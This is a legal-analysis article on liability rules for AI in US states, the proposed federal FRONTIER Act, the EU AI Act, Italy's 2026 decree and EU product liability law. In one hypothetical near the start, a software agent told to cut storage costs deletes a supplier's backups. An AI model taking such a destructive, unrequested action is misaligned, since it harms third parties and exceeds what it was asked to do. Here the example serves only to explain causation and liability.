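State legislatures have begun to write liability rules that name AI, but they don't know whether Congress will displace those rules and may not find out soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A federal AI statute might forbid a new state rule, and a federal court hearing a case under state law might not apply it. Avoiding one of these problems can make the other worse, because federal courts must generally apply a state's "substantive" law, while the FRONTIER Act would forbid new "substantive obligations".

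### Rules about who pays

California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 and enactment on October 13, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

Under AB 316, defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. Senators amended the bill in September to clarify this, according to an analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The bill does not change the ordinary duty of care.

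Suppose a customer tells a software agent to cut storage costs, and the agent deletes a supplier's backups. The supplier sues the agent's developer. The developer might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's unexpected crime sometimes does. California's AB 316 bars that argument, but the developer can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen the deletion, or that the customer ignored a warning. The case would then depend largely on what the developer's tests had shown.

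The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. Even Lyons, who opposes special liability rules for AI, supports Utah's similar provision.

The law gives developers a reason to find out how their agents misbehave, but it can also discourage testing. A test that reveals a danger makes the danger foreseeable, so a cynical lawyer might advise against running it. In negligence cases, courts partly address this by considering what a reasonable developer would have known, so ignorance is a poor defence when the test would have cost little.

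A bill that Senator Victoria Gu introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have gone much further, but it did not pass that year. It would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the user when a model did something that would be a tort if a human did it. The rule would have applied only if neither the user nor an intermediary intended or could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

Strict liability would matter most for harm that remains after a developer has taken reasonable care. If a company's agents still do $30 million of damage a year to strangers, the company owes nothing under negligence but the full $30 million under strict liability. Strict liability would therefore give the company a reason to pay for research into better safeguards, even if no claimant could prove it had a duty to fund it. If the agents earned the company only $20 million a year, it would do better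 to withdraw them.

California's SB 243, also enacted in October 2025, relies on a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations of it. Operators of companion chatbots must maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can recover actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. Few people would hire a lawyer over one missing reminder, but a suit for 20,000 injured users could be worth $20 million, so operators have to take small, widespread failures seriously.

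### Rules about proof and information

A legislature can also keep the standard of care and change how the parties prove whether the developer met it. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since replaced, gave companies that followed its requirements a rebuttable presumption that they had used reasonable care. This would have helped companies because the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, would have had to rebut the presumption, even though Lyons objected that it was "only" a presumption in return for meeting onerous requirements.

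A safe harbour goes further by giving a company a complete defence if it meets certain conditions. Texas's AI statute protects a company from state penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing, including tests in which people attack the system to find weaknesses. This addresses the worry that testing creates damaging evidence. However, a legislature might choose conditions that are easy to document but do little for safety.

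Whistleblower laws help bring out information that might otherwise never reach a court. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A manager who is thinking of overruling a safety team therefore has to consider that someone on the team could later give evidence about the decision.

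States can also make developers keep records. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep their test results for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. Courts already penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a duty like this starts earlier, before anyone has suffered harm. The duty also makes it harder for a developer to explain why it has no records.

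Rules on machine-generated evidence affect developers less directly. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment. It would require a party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness to show that the output meets the reliability standards for expert testimony. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. In 2025 Louisiana instead required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it.

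Such rules can hurt claimants as well as companies. A family might use an AI system to sort two million conversations and count how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm. If no expert testified, the proposed rule would require the family to prove that the sorting was reliable. Companies that sell AI tools for litigation would have a reason to measure and publish the tools' error rates.

### How a safety framework becomes evidence of negligence

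A claimant can use a developer's safety framework in court without any new evidence rule. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury may treat a company's policies as evidence of which dangers it knew about and which precautions it considered practical.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that two outside teams will try to get each model to help with cyberattacks before it is released. A manager releases a model after only one team has finished, and an attacker uses it to destroy a hospital's records. The hospital can show the jury the promise and the release date. The developer can hardly argue that a second test was impractical when it had promised one, but the hospital still has to prove that the test would probably have prevented the attack. If the framework lists loss of control as a danger, the developer would also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent acting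 on its own.

Courts generally don't treat a company's own policy as the standard of care, because a company that aimed higher than the law required would then be worse off than one that promised nothing. Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that missed storm warnings because they had no working radios, Judge Hand found the owners at fault even though few other owners supplied radios. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

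A statute can make it illegal for a developer to break its own published framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would do the same nationally. In many states, violating a safety statute is negligence per se, which means that an unexcused violation by itself establishes a lack of reasonable care.

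Under California's Evidence Code, breaching a statute instead creates a rebuttable presumption of negligence. The claimant has to show that the breach caused her injury and that lawmakers wrote the statute to prevent that kind of harm to people like her.

That last condition would exclude most chatbot cases because frontier frameworks deal with catastrophic risk. The parents of one teenager would struggle to show that a law about mass casualties was meant to prevent his death. The presumption would help most after a very large disaster, when the developer may be least able to pay damages.

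The FRONTIER Act would also produce a great deal of evidence. The yearly auditors would have to describe any material deviation from the framework and the reasons for it. After each assessment report, a very large developer would have 14 days to state in writing what it had done or planned to do about the verifier's recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If a developer declined a cheap correction and the danger then became real, this record would be very strong evidence for a claimant.

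A favourable opinion would help the developer almost as much. In most states, compliance with a government standard is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof of it.

To stop developers from promising little in their frameworks, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. If a company improves its safeguards after an accident, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 and similar state rules generally bar a claimant from using the improvements to prove that the company had been negligent.

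### Would the new rules be "new substantive obligations"?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act bans new substantive obligations on AI developers only in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A law that "targets" developers loses the exemption for generally applicable laws, but it needs an exemption only if the ban covers it.

AB 316 shows why the order matters. It names AI, so it is probably not "generally applicable" as Bullock understands the phrase. California could reply that the law doesn't target developers, because it treats a hospital that uses AI the same way as the company that built the AI. But California may not need to win that argument, because AB 316 does not make developers disclose, audit or report anything.

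Lori Trahan's office, in its summary, describes section 9 as matching preemption to the functions the Act takes over, which supports treating the three subjects as a real limit. The table applies the section's wording to each kind of rule and does not cover implied preemption.

| State rule | Does it impose an obligation in one of the three subjects? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy defence (AB 316) | No | Survives |
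| Strict liability for harm by a model (Rhode Island's bill) | No, although it targets developers | Probably survives |
| Chatbot duties with private suits (SB 243) | Mostly no, but its annual reports might count as incident reporting | Mostly survives |
| Duty to keep test records | No, since keeping records is not disclosing them | Probably survives |
| Presumption of negligence if there was no outside audit | Yes, in effect | Probably displaced |
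| Safe harbour for developers that get an outside audit | It concerns auditing but is optional | Probably survives |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | No, since the employee makes the report and not the developer | Mostly survives |
| Rules on machine-generated evidence | No | Survives |

Only one requirement in SB 243 is at risk of preemption. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. A company that both builds and runs its chatbot could argue that these referrals fall within the FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting subject, which may not be limited to catastrophic risk. The exemption for laws that protect minors might save part of the reporting requirement, but the requirement also covers adult users.

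The whistleblower provisions have a similar weak point. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to employees who report a danger anonymously. A developer could object to the updates because the transparency subject covers disclosure to any "other person". It would have much more trouble objecting to the ban on retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it has no protection against retaliation that could replace California's.

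Presumptions need more careful drafting. If a state presumed that a developer without an outside audit was careless, developers could still legally refuse an audit, but most would buy one to avoid the presumption. A court that looks at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did with California's ban on meat sales, would probably treat this as an auditing requirement. A safe harbour is easier to defend because a developer that ignores it is no worse off. That would change if the state first imposed severe liability and then made an audit the only way to avoid it.

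Strict liability faces a different objection. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model passed this assessment and later caused a disaster, a developer held strictly liable could argue that the state was obstructing Congress's decision to accept models whose benefits exceed their risks.

This argument seems weak on the bill's current text. Having to pay for harm does not stop anyone from releasing a beneficial model, and nothing in the bill suggests that Congress wants strangers to bear the cost. ARI, an advocacy group on AI policy, complains that the bill lets AI companies decide for themselves whether releasing a high-risk model is worth it. If companies had to pay for harm to strangers, they would at least have to consider that harm when deciding.

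Other federal wordings would give different results. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended civil liability requirements along with others, putting both AB 316 and the Rhode Island bill at serious risk. Trahan's proposed federal floor would preserve most of the rules that help injured people, but it might override a generous state safe harbour for developers.

### Which rules follow a case into federal court?

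Even a state rule that Congress has not overridden may not apply in federal court. A federal court can hear a claim under state law if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A company that faces such a claim in state court can often move it to federal court. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that federal courts must apply state substantive law in these cases, including law made by state judges. Federal courts still follow federal procedure when they hear these claims.

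A company sued in its home state's courts usually cannot move the case to federal court on the ground that the parties come from different states. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, so they would find it harder to avoid California's procedural rules than Florida's.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berk v. Choy* (2026) concerned a state rule that protected defendants. Harold Berk injured his ankle on a trip to Delaware and sued a doctor and a hospital for malpractice. Delaware law requires a malpractice complaint to include an affidavit of merit, in which a medical professional states that there are reasonable grounds to believe each defendant was negligent. Berk could not get the affidavit in time.

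A federal trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal. The appeals court considered the requirement substantive because it could decide the outcome and because ignoring it would encourage claimants to choose federal court. On January 20, 2026, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the requirement does not apply in federal court.

Justice Barrett, writing for eight justices, did not decide whether Delaware's rule was substantive, because a valid Federal Rule of Civil Procedure displaces a state rule on the same question either way. Rule 8 requires only "a short and plain statement of the claim", and the Court held that a claimant does not have to provide anything more about the merits at the start. Justice Jackson reached the same result through other federal rules.

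The Court distinguished a 1949 case, *Cohen v. Beneficial*. The state law in that case required shareholders who sued on a company's behalf to post a bond in advance and to pay the company's legal costs if they lost. Federal courts had to apply the law because it created a liability that no federal rule addressed.

A state that wanted to protect AI developers from weak suits might copy Delaware and require an affidavit from a machine-learning expert. After *Berk*, claimants in federal court could ignore that requirement. Mann, in *Justices reject state limits on malpractice actions for cases in federal court*, doubts that the decision will have a major effect on malpractice litigation. Bloomberg Government's *A Sleeper Supreme Court Case Opens Door to More Frivolous Suits* (2026), an opinion article, expects that defendants will reconsider moving cases to federal court and that state legislatures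 will lose ways to screen out frivolous suits. The Bloomberg article may be closer to the truth for AI, because the person hurt and the developer will often come from different states, which can put their case in federal court.

Limits on class actions have the same problem. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the federal rule on class actions displaced a New York law that barred class actions seeking certain statutory penalties. So if a state let each chatbot user sue for $1,000 but tried to protect small companies by forbidding class actions, a federal court might allow a class action anyway.

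*Berk* also limits rules that favour claimants. A state might require developers to hand over their safety tests with their first response to a lawsuit. The federal rules already set out what each side must disclose and when, so a federal court would almost certainly follow them instead of the state's requirement. It would also apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, not Louisiana's law, when deciding whether to admit a machine's output.

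Federal courts would generally apply state rules that define liability, such as strict liability and private rights of action. AB 316 is probably one of these rules because it determines whether an AI system's autonomy excuses the defendant, and no federal rule covers that question. A developer could still argue that AB 316 is procedural because it governs what a defendant "may not assert".

The Federal Rules of Evidence make some state evidence rules apply in federal court. Under Rule 302, state law governs the effect of a presumption on a state-law claim. Rule 501 does the same for privileges. A state could therefore encourage candid safety reviews by creating a privilege that keeps them out of lawsuits, and a federal court hearing a claim under that state's law would have to respect it. The privilege would also make it harder for injured people to prove what the developer knew.

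A harder case is a state presumption that a developer without safety records did no safety testing. Federal Rule of Evidence 302 seems to make that presumption apply in federal court. But under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), when a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, the judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. A developer would argue, citing *Berk*, that this rule displaces the state's presumption. The claimant's best answer is that Rule 37(e) covers lost records, not tests that the developer never recorded.

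### The two meanings of "substantive"

Federal courts have long treated the burden of proof as substantive under *Erie*. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court held that state law decides who must prove that an injured plaintiff was also careless. A federal court would therefore normally apply a state rule that made AI developers prove their models did not cause an injury.

A developer could then argue under the FRONTIER Act that, if the burden of proof is substantive, a state that shifts it onto developers has imposed a new substantive obligation on them.

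The argument assumes that the word means the same thing in both places, but it need not. In *Guaranty Trust v. York* (1945), the Supreme Court warned that the line between substance and procedure depends on the problem a court is trying to solve. The Court applied that view to filing deadlines in *Sun Oil v. Wortman* (1988). Although filing deadlines are substantive under *Erie*, the Court treated them as procedural when it held that Kansas could apply its own deadline to claims governed by other states' law.

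*Erie* is meant to stop the choice between a state and a federal court from deciding who wins. The burden of proof can decide who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced, so it makes sense to treat it as substantive under *Erie*. Section 9, by contrast, is meant to stop states from adding to developers' duties in three subjects, and a burden of proof does not order a developer to do anything. It might encourage developers to keep better records, but *Bates* held that a reason to act is not a requirement.

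The FRONTIER Act's provisions on suits against verifiers offer only a weak clue, too weak to rely on, about whether its drafters regarded burdens of proof and discovery as substantive. The provisions set the burden of proof and restrict discovery in paragraphs separate from the one that takes the "substantive law" from the states, so a court could infer that the drafters did not regard either as substantive. But the paragraph on substantive law also provides that state law gives way to the rest of the section, and the drafters may have included that because they thought state burdens of proof would otherwise apply.

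States can reduce the risk by writing a single burden rule that applies to all products and avoids the Act's three subjects. For example, a rule could shift the burden of proving causation to the defendant whenever the defendant alone holds the records that would show the cause. It would cover car makers and drug companies as well as AI developers, and federal courts would apply it under *Erie*. California's older rule on design defects already shifts a burden in a similar way.

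This approach works less well for disclosure. To get around the federal discovery rules, a state could give injured people a right to a developer's test results before they sue. Such a right would be more likely to count as substantive under *Erie*, but it would also create a new obligation to disclose information to an "other person", which section 9 forbids when the tests concern catastrophic risk. If the state used ordinary discovery instead, it would probably avoid section 9, but the federal rules would apply in federal court.

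The second choice is much better for claimants. Federal discovery already covers relevant test results, within limits of cost and privilege, and the Court acknowledged in *Berk* that claimants can get to discovery fairly easily, even with claims that are likely to fail.

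## What does the EU's AI Act leave to national law?

In the EU, the higher law is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. It sets duties for providers, who put AI systems or models on the market under their own name, and for deployers, who use AI systems in their work. But it gives an injured person no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove claims for damages, but withdrew it in 2025. Italy has since written its own rules.

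### How the Act limits national rules

The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, gives Articles 16 and 114 of the EU Treaty as the Act's legal basis. Article 16 concerns data protection and supports the limits on police use of biometric identification. Nearly all the other provisions are based on Article 114, which lets the EU replace differing national laws with common ones so that goods and services can move freely between member states.

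This basis matters because a stricter national rule could bring back the trade barrier that the common rule removed. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, so a court would still have to find that the Act's articles cover the matter.

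The Court of Justice has enforced similar product laws strictly. Germany thought the European standards for some pipe seals, insulation and doors had gaps, so it required national approval even for products that carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. In *Commission v Germany* (2014), the Court held that Germany should have used the EU's procedure for challenging the standards. By the same reasoning, Spain could not require a CE-marked hiring system to pass a Spanish bias test, even if that test were better.

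Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives governments that find the Act too weak a limited right to go further. A government can ask the Commission for permission to keep an existing stricter law, for example to protect public security or health. To introduce a new law, it must show new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that country, and few dangers from AI would meet those conditions.

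Member states have more freedom to legislate where the Act does not apply. It excludes military and national security uses, as well as research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. A member state could therefore argue that it may require laboratories to isolate experimental models, much as California wants a judge to order OpenAI to do. A developer would reply that the Act's first recital mentions "development". The state seems to have the better argument, since a recital cannot widen the scope set by a binding article. But the Act's duties for the most capable models include some work before release, such as testing, and a court might decide that those duties already cover the subject.

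### What the text leaves open

The AI Act most clearly leaves room for national law in the protection of workers. Article 2(11), quoted in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lets member states keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI systems. France could, for instance, require an employer to prove that a dismissal based on an AI score was fair, though it could not use this provision to tell the software's provider how to train the model.

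Member states also write the rules on penalties, within EU limits. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's new decree also makes it a crime to endanger people's lives by failing to adopt safety or human oversight measures for a high-risk system, punishable by one to five years in prison.

The wording of that offence seems to have changed after the June draft. That draft, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), covered failure to adopt measures "suitable" for preventing a system's malfunction or alteration, which might have let prosecutors demand safeguards that the Act does not require. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) describes the final offence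 as failure to adopt the measures prescribed for high-risk systems, a wording that fits EU law better.

Each member state chooses the authorities that supervise AI systems on its market. Italy chose its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency. But this choice gives states little influence over frontier developers, because only the Commission supervises and fines the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

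The Act is less clear about liability. Recital 9, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, preserves people's remedies under other EU law, including compensation for defective products, but does not mention national negligence law. However, another recital is written on the assumption that national law already offers effective remedies to people harmed by AI systems, and Article 85 lets people complain to an authority without giving up their other remedies in court. These provisions make it unlikely that the EU meant to abolish national damages claims. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Silkwood*, relying on what Congress had assumed about lawsuits.

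### Which duties apply now?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its most detailed requirements.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
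| Bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus delays the high-risk rules, but it is not a broad pause, as National Law Review warns companies, and the transparency duties kept their date, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses. The delay matters more for lawsuits than these summaries suggest, because the high-risk rules make providers assess risks, keep technical documentation and design systems that record events automatically. Until those rules apply, a company may not have the documents that an injured person would ask a court to order it to disclose.

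Member states can still apply their ordinary liability law during the postponement. A hospital that uses a diagnostic system carelessly in 2026 can be liable for negligence, even though its specific duties under the Act start later.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to cover fault-based claims outside contract. As in American negligence cases, causation is often the hardest part to prove, because people outside the company may be unable to tell why a system produced a particular output.

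The proposal would have left the definition of fault mostly to national law and changed how people prove their claims. A claimant with a plausible claim who had asked for evidence about a high-risk system and been refused could have asked a court to order its disclosure. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care, though the defendant could have rebutted this presumption.

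The second tool was a rebuttable presumption of causation. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the harm. If it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it had. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove.

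Suppose a bank skips a required check on its fraud detection system, and the system wrongly freezes a shopkeeper's account for three weeks. She can show that the bank skipped the check and that the freeze cost her €30,000 in sales, but not that the check would have caught the error. Under the presumption, the bank would instead have had to prove that the error would have happened anyway.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The timing raised suspicion because US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal already had poor prospects. The European Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature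 and unnecessary, according to Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*.

Wiggin reported that Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the AI liability proposal, accused the Commission of opting for legal uncertainty and a "Wild West approach" that would help only the largest technology companies. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, also described resistance from some member states. The Commission still decided to withdraw the proposal at a meeting on 16 July 2025 and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

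Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some merit, because the proposal was a minimum harmonisation measure and each state could have given claimants more help than it required. But withdrawing it also removed the common minimum, which is unlikely to make national laws more alike.

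The committee's objection is stronger. The EU had just adopted the AI Act and a new Product Liability Directive, and nobody yet knew how well they would work. The directive covers software and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, but it applies only to defective products and certain kinds of harm. It would not help the shopkeeper, whose loss was purely financial and whose complaint was about the bank's conduct, so people like her depend on national fault law.

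The Commission left open whether it would make a new proposal or try something different, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

### Italy's version

Italy took up civil liability for AI while the Commission was abandoning the subject. Law 132 of 23 September 2025, published as Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), adds no duties beyond the EU ones, as Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull’intelligenza artificiale* notes. But Article 24 instructed the government to create civil liability protections for people harmed by AI systems, including rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk classes and the duties attached to them.

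The government used this power within a year to issue Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, in force since 30 September. NT+ Diritto lists four tools the decree gives injured people: access to technical documentation, a presumption of causation, the option to sue in a court near their home, and a direct claim against the defendant's insurer. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* describes a second decree, no. 179, which took effect on 23 October and adapts Italian law to other parts of the AI Act.

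According to the explanatory report on the June draft, the government borrowed from the withdrawn directive. The draft went further than the directive in some respects.

| | Withdrawn EU proposal | Italian draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure covers | High-risk systems, in fault claims outside contract | Any AI system, in any damages claim |
| If the defendant refuses | Court presumes a breach of the duty of care | Court may draw inferences; for documents required by the AI Act, it may treat the claimant's facts as admitted |
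| Court presumes | That the fault led to the output | That a breach of the AI Act led to the harm |
| Claimant still proves | Fault, harm, and that the output caused the harm | Breach, fault and harm |

The difference in the third row could decide cases. Suppose a pensioner in Bologna loses €40,000 by following bad investment advice from a chatbot that, in breach of the AI Act, never identified itself as one. The missing notice did not make the advice any worse, so the EU presumption, which linked fault to the system's output, would not have helped him. The Italian presumption would let the court presume that the missing notice caused his loss. The company would then have to show that he would have followed the advice even with the notice, perhaps because he had used the same chatbot for months and knew what it was.

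Article 24 seemed to call for a burden of proof that varied by risk class. The draft's explanatory report describes the presumption as adjusted to the risk class, but the rule itself is the same for every breach of the Act. Risk class matters only indirectly, because high-risk systems carry more duties that can be breached. The presumption will therefore have little effect before December 2027, when most of those duties begin.

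The drafting is also circular. According to the explanatory report, the presumption applies where the harm "derives from" a breach of the AI Act, but that link is what the court is supposed to presume. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the final decree, uses much the same words. Italian judges will probably read them as requiring the claimant only to allege the link, since the presumption would otherwise be useless, but defendants can argue that the claimant must prove it.

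In a memo published by Italy's lower house (Camera dei deputati, 2026), Meta described the rules as reversing the burden of proof when a company breaches the AI Act, but they reverse it only for causation. The claimant must still prove the breach and the fault, and may need the company's documents to do so.

The draft's disclosure rule suits that purpose well. A claimant must present facts that make her claim plausible. The judge may then order the other side to produce evidence about how the system works, while protecting trade secrets. The draft names the risk management files, event records and technical documentation that the AI Act requires. A company that has lost these records or never written them risks having the judge accept the claimant's account, so the rule gives companies a reason to comply with the Act even where no regulator is checking.

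The rule is weaker against companies that are not defendants. Many businesses build their products on another company's model, and the developer of that model may hold the most useful evidence. If the claimant has sued only the business, the draft would impose a fine of €1,500 to €10,000 on a developer that refused to hand over evidence. A frontier developer might pay this to keep its test results private, so the claimant would do better to sue the developer too.

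The direct claim against insurers only partly addresses the problem of defendants who cannot pay. NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) points out that the draft did not require anyone to take out insurance.

### Fault law that needs no AI statute

Other member states can reach similar results through their general law. German courts, for example, have shifted the burden of proof without legislation. In a 1968 case, a farmer had lost thousands of chickens after a vet injected them with contaminated vaccine. The Federal Court of Justice held that once the farmer had shown that the vaccine was defective, its manufacturer had to prove that it had not been at fault, because only the manufacturer knew what had happened in its factory. The same reasoning suits AI developers, who know much more than claimants about how their systems were built.

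Under German law, courts also award damages for the culpable breach of a statute that protects individuals. Whether particular duties in the AI Act count as protective in this sense is an open question. The ban on manipulative systems that cause significant harm almost certainly should count, but a duty to register a system in a database probably should not.

In France, a person who has custody of a thing can be liable for harm it causes, even if that person was not at fault. Lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing" and whether its developer or its user has custody of it. Italy has an older rule for dangerous activities, under which the defendant must prove that it took every suitable precaution. An Italian court that applied this rule to an AI system would help the claimant more than the 2026 decree does, because the defendant would also have to disprove fault.

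### Can a court demand more than the Act requires?

A presumption of causation does not tell providers how to build their systems, so it is unlikely to conflict with the AI Act. The standard of care is a harder problem. Suppose in 2029 a hospital in Milan uses a CE-marked triage system that meets all the Act's requirements. The system ranks a woman with unusual heart attack symptoms as non-urgent, and she dies in the waiting room. Her family asks the court to find the provider at fault. Experts testify that a second alarm for such symptoms would have cost the provider €50,000, and that its engineers had suggested one.

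The provider would answer that the Act already determines how safe a triage system has to be. If Italian judges can require a second alarm, Polish judges can require a different one, and the provider will have to meet the requirements of the strictest court in Europe. Article 114 exists to prevent that, and in *Commission v Germany* the Court did not let a member state fill what it saw as gaps in the standards. The provider could add that the Act has a procedure for systems that comply but are still dangerous. A national authority can order changes, and the Commission then reviews whether the order was justified, but it does not review a new safeguard that a judge imposes through a damages award.

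The same procedure helps the family because it shows that the EU legislature did not regard compliance as proof of safety. An award of damages also leaves the provider free to sell its system. The Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in *CMC Motorradcenter* (1993), where German case law made a motorcycle dealer liable for not warning a buyer about warranty problems with an imported bike. The Court thought the effect on trade was too uncertain and indirect to break the rules on free movement. However, that case did not involve a harmonised product law.

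*Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) is a closer parallel. Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants made with industrial silicone, and she sued the German body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court held that national law, not EU medical device law, determines whether such a body owes damages to patients, subject to the same two limits that apply to national court procedure. But the Court also interpreted the certifier's duties under the directive and found no general duty to make surprise inspections. A provider could therefore argue that EU law defines what counts as a breach and leaves liability for it to national law.

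The family has the better case on damages, in part because the Act's requirements are open-ended. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable", and a court that finds a €50,000 alarm necessary may just be applying that standard. The Act also expressly sets some duties as minimums. For example, companies must keep a system's automatic records for at least six months, so a court that thought two years reasonable would not contradict the Act. A conflict would need a precise EU requirement and a national judgment that contradicted it.

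An injunction would be much riskier than damages. If the Milan court ordered the provider to add the alarm before selling another system in Italy, it would be doing roughly what the German building authorities did.

Under Italy's draft decree, compliance with the AI Act, even if certified, would not by itself release a defendant from liability, though the court could count it as evidence of care. This resembles the savings clause in the US vehicle safety statute, but Congress wrote that clause and could decide how far its own law displaced state law. Italy cannot decide how far EU law displaces national law, so its clause would bind Italian judges only if the Court of Justice agrees that the Act leaves room for it.

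The Act is less likely to block claims against deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer's duties to follow the instructions and arrange human oversight do not affect its other duties under national law. The family could therefore argue that the hospital should have had a nurse check every patient with chest pain, whatever the provider's manual required.

Developers of general-purpose models could also argue that a national judge may not decide whether they tested a model adequately, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for them. The argument seems weak, since a judge who compensates a victim is not supervising the company. National courts have long awarded damages for breaches of EU competition law, which the Commission also enforces. But a judge might hesitate to find a developer careless if the Commission had already examined and approved the same tests.

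No court appears to have ruled on whether fault law can require more than the AI Act does, which is unsurprising because most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. In a suitable case, any national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court of last resort normally must. A reference usually takes well over a year, so providers of high-risk systems may have to comply with the Act for some time before they know whether compliance is enough to satisfy fault law.

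## How far can national courts vary the proof of a defect under EU product liability law?

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives injured people a right to damages, which the AI Act does not. It holds manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

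The new directive gives national courts less freedom over proof than the old one did. It specifies when courts must order a manufacturer to disclose documents and when they must presume a defect. Member states still control much of the procedure around those rules, and they can hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

### Software, models and chatbots

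American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. The directive mostly settles this for Europe by defining software as a product, whether customers install it on a phone or use it through the cloud. According to the preamble, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

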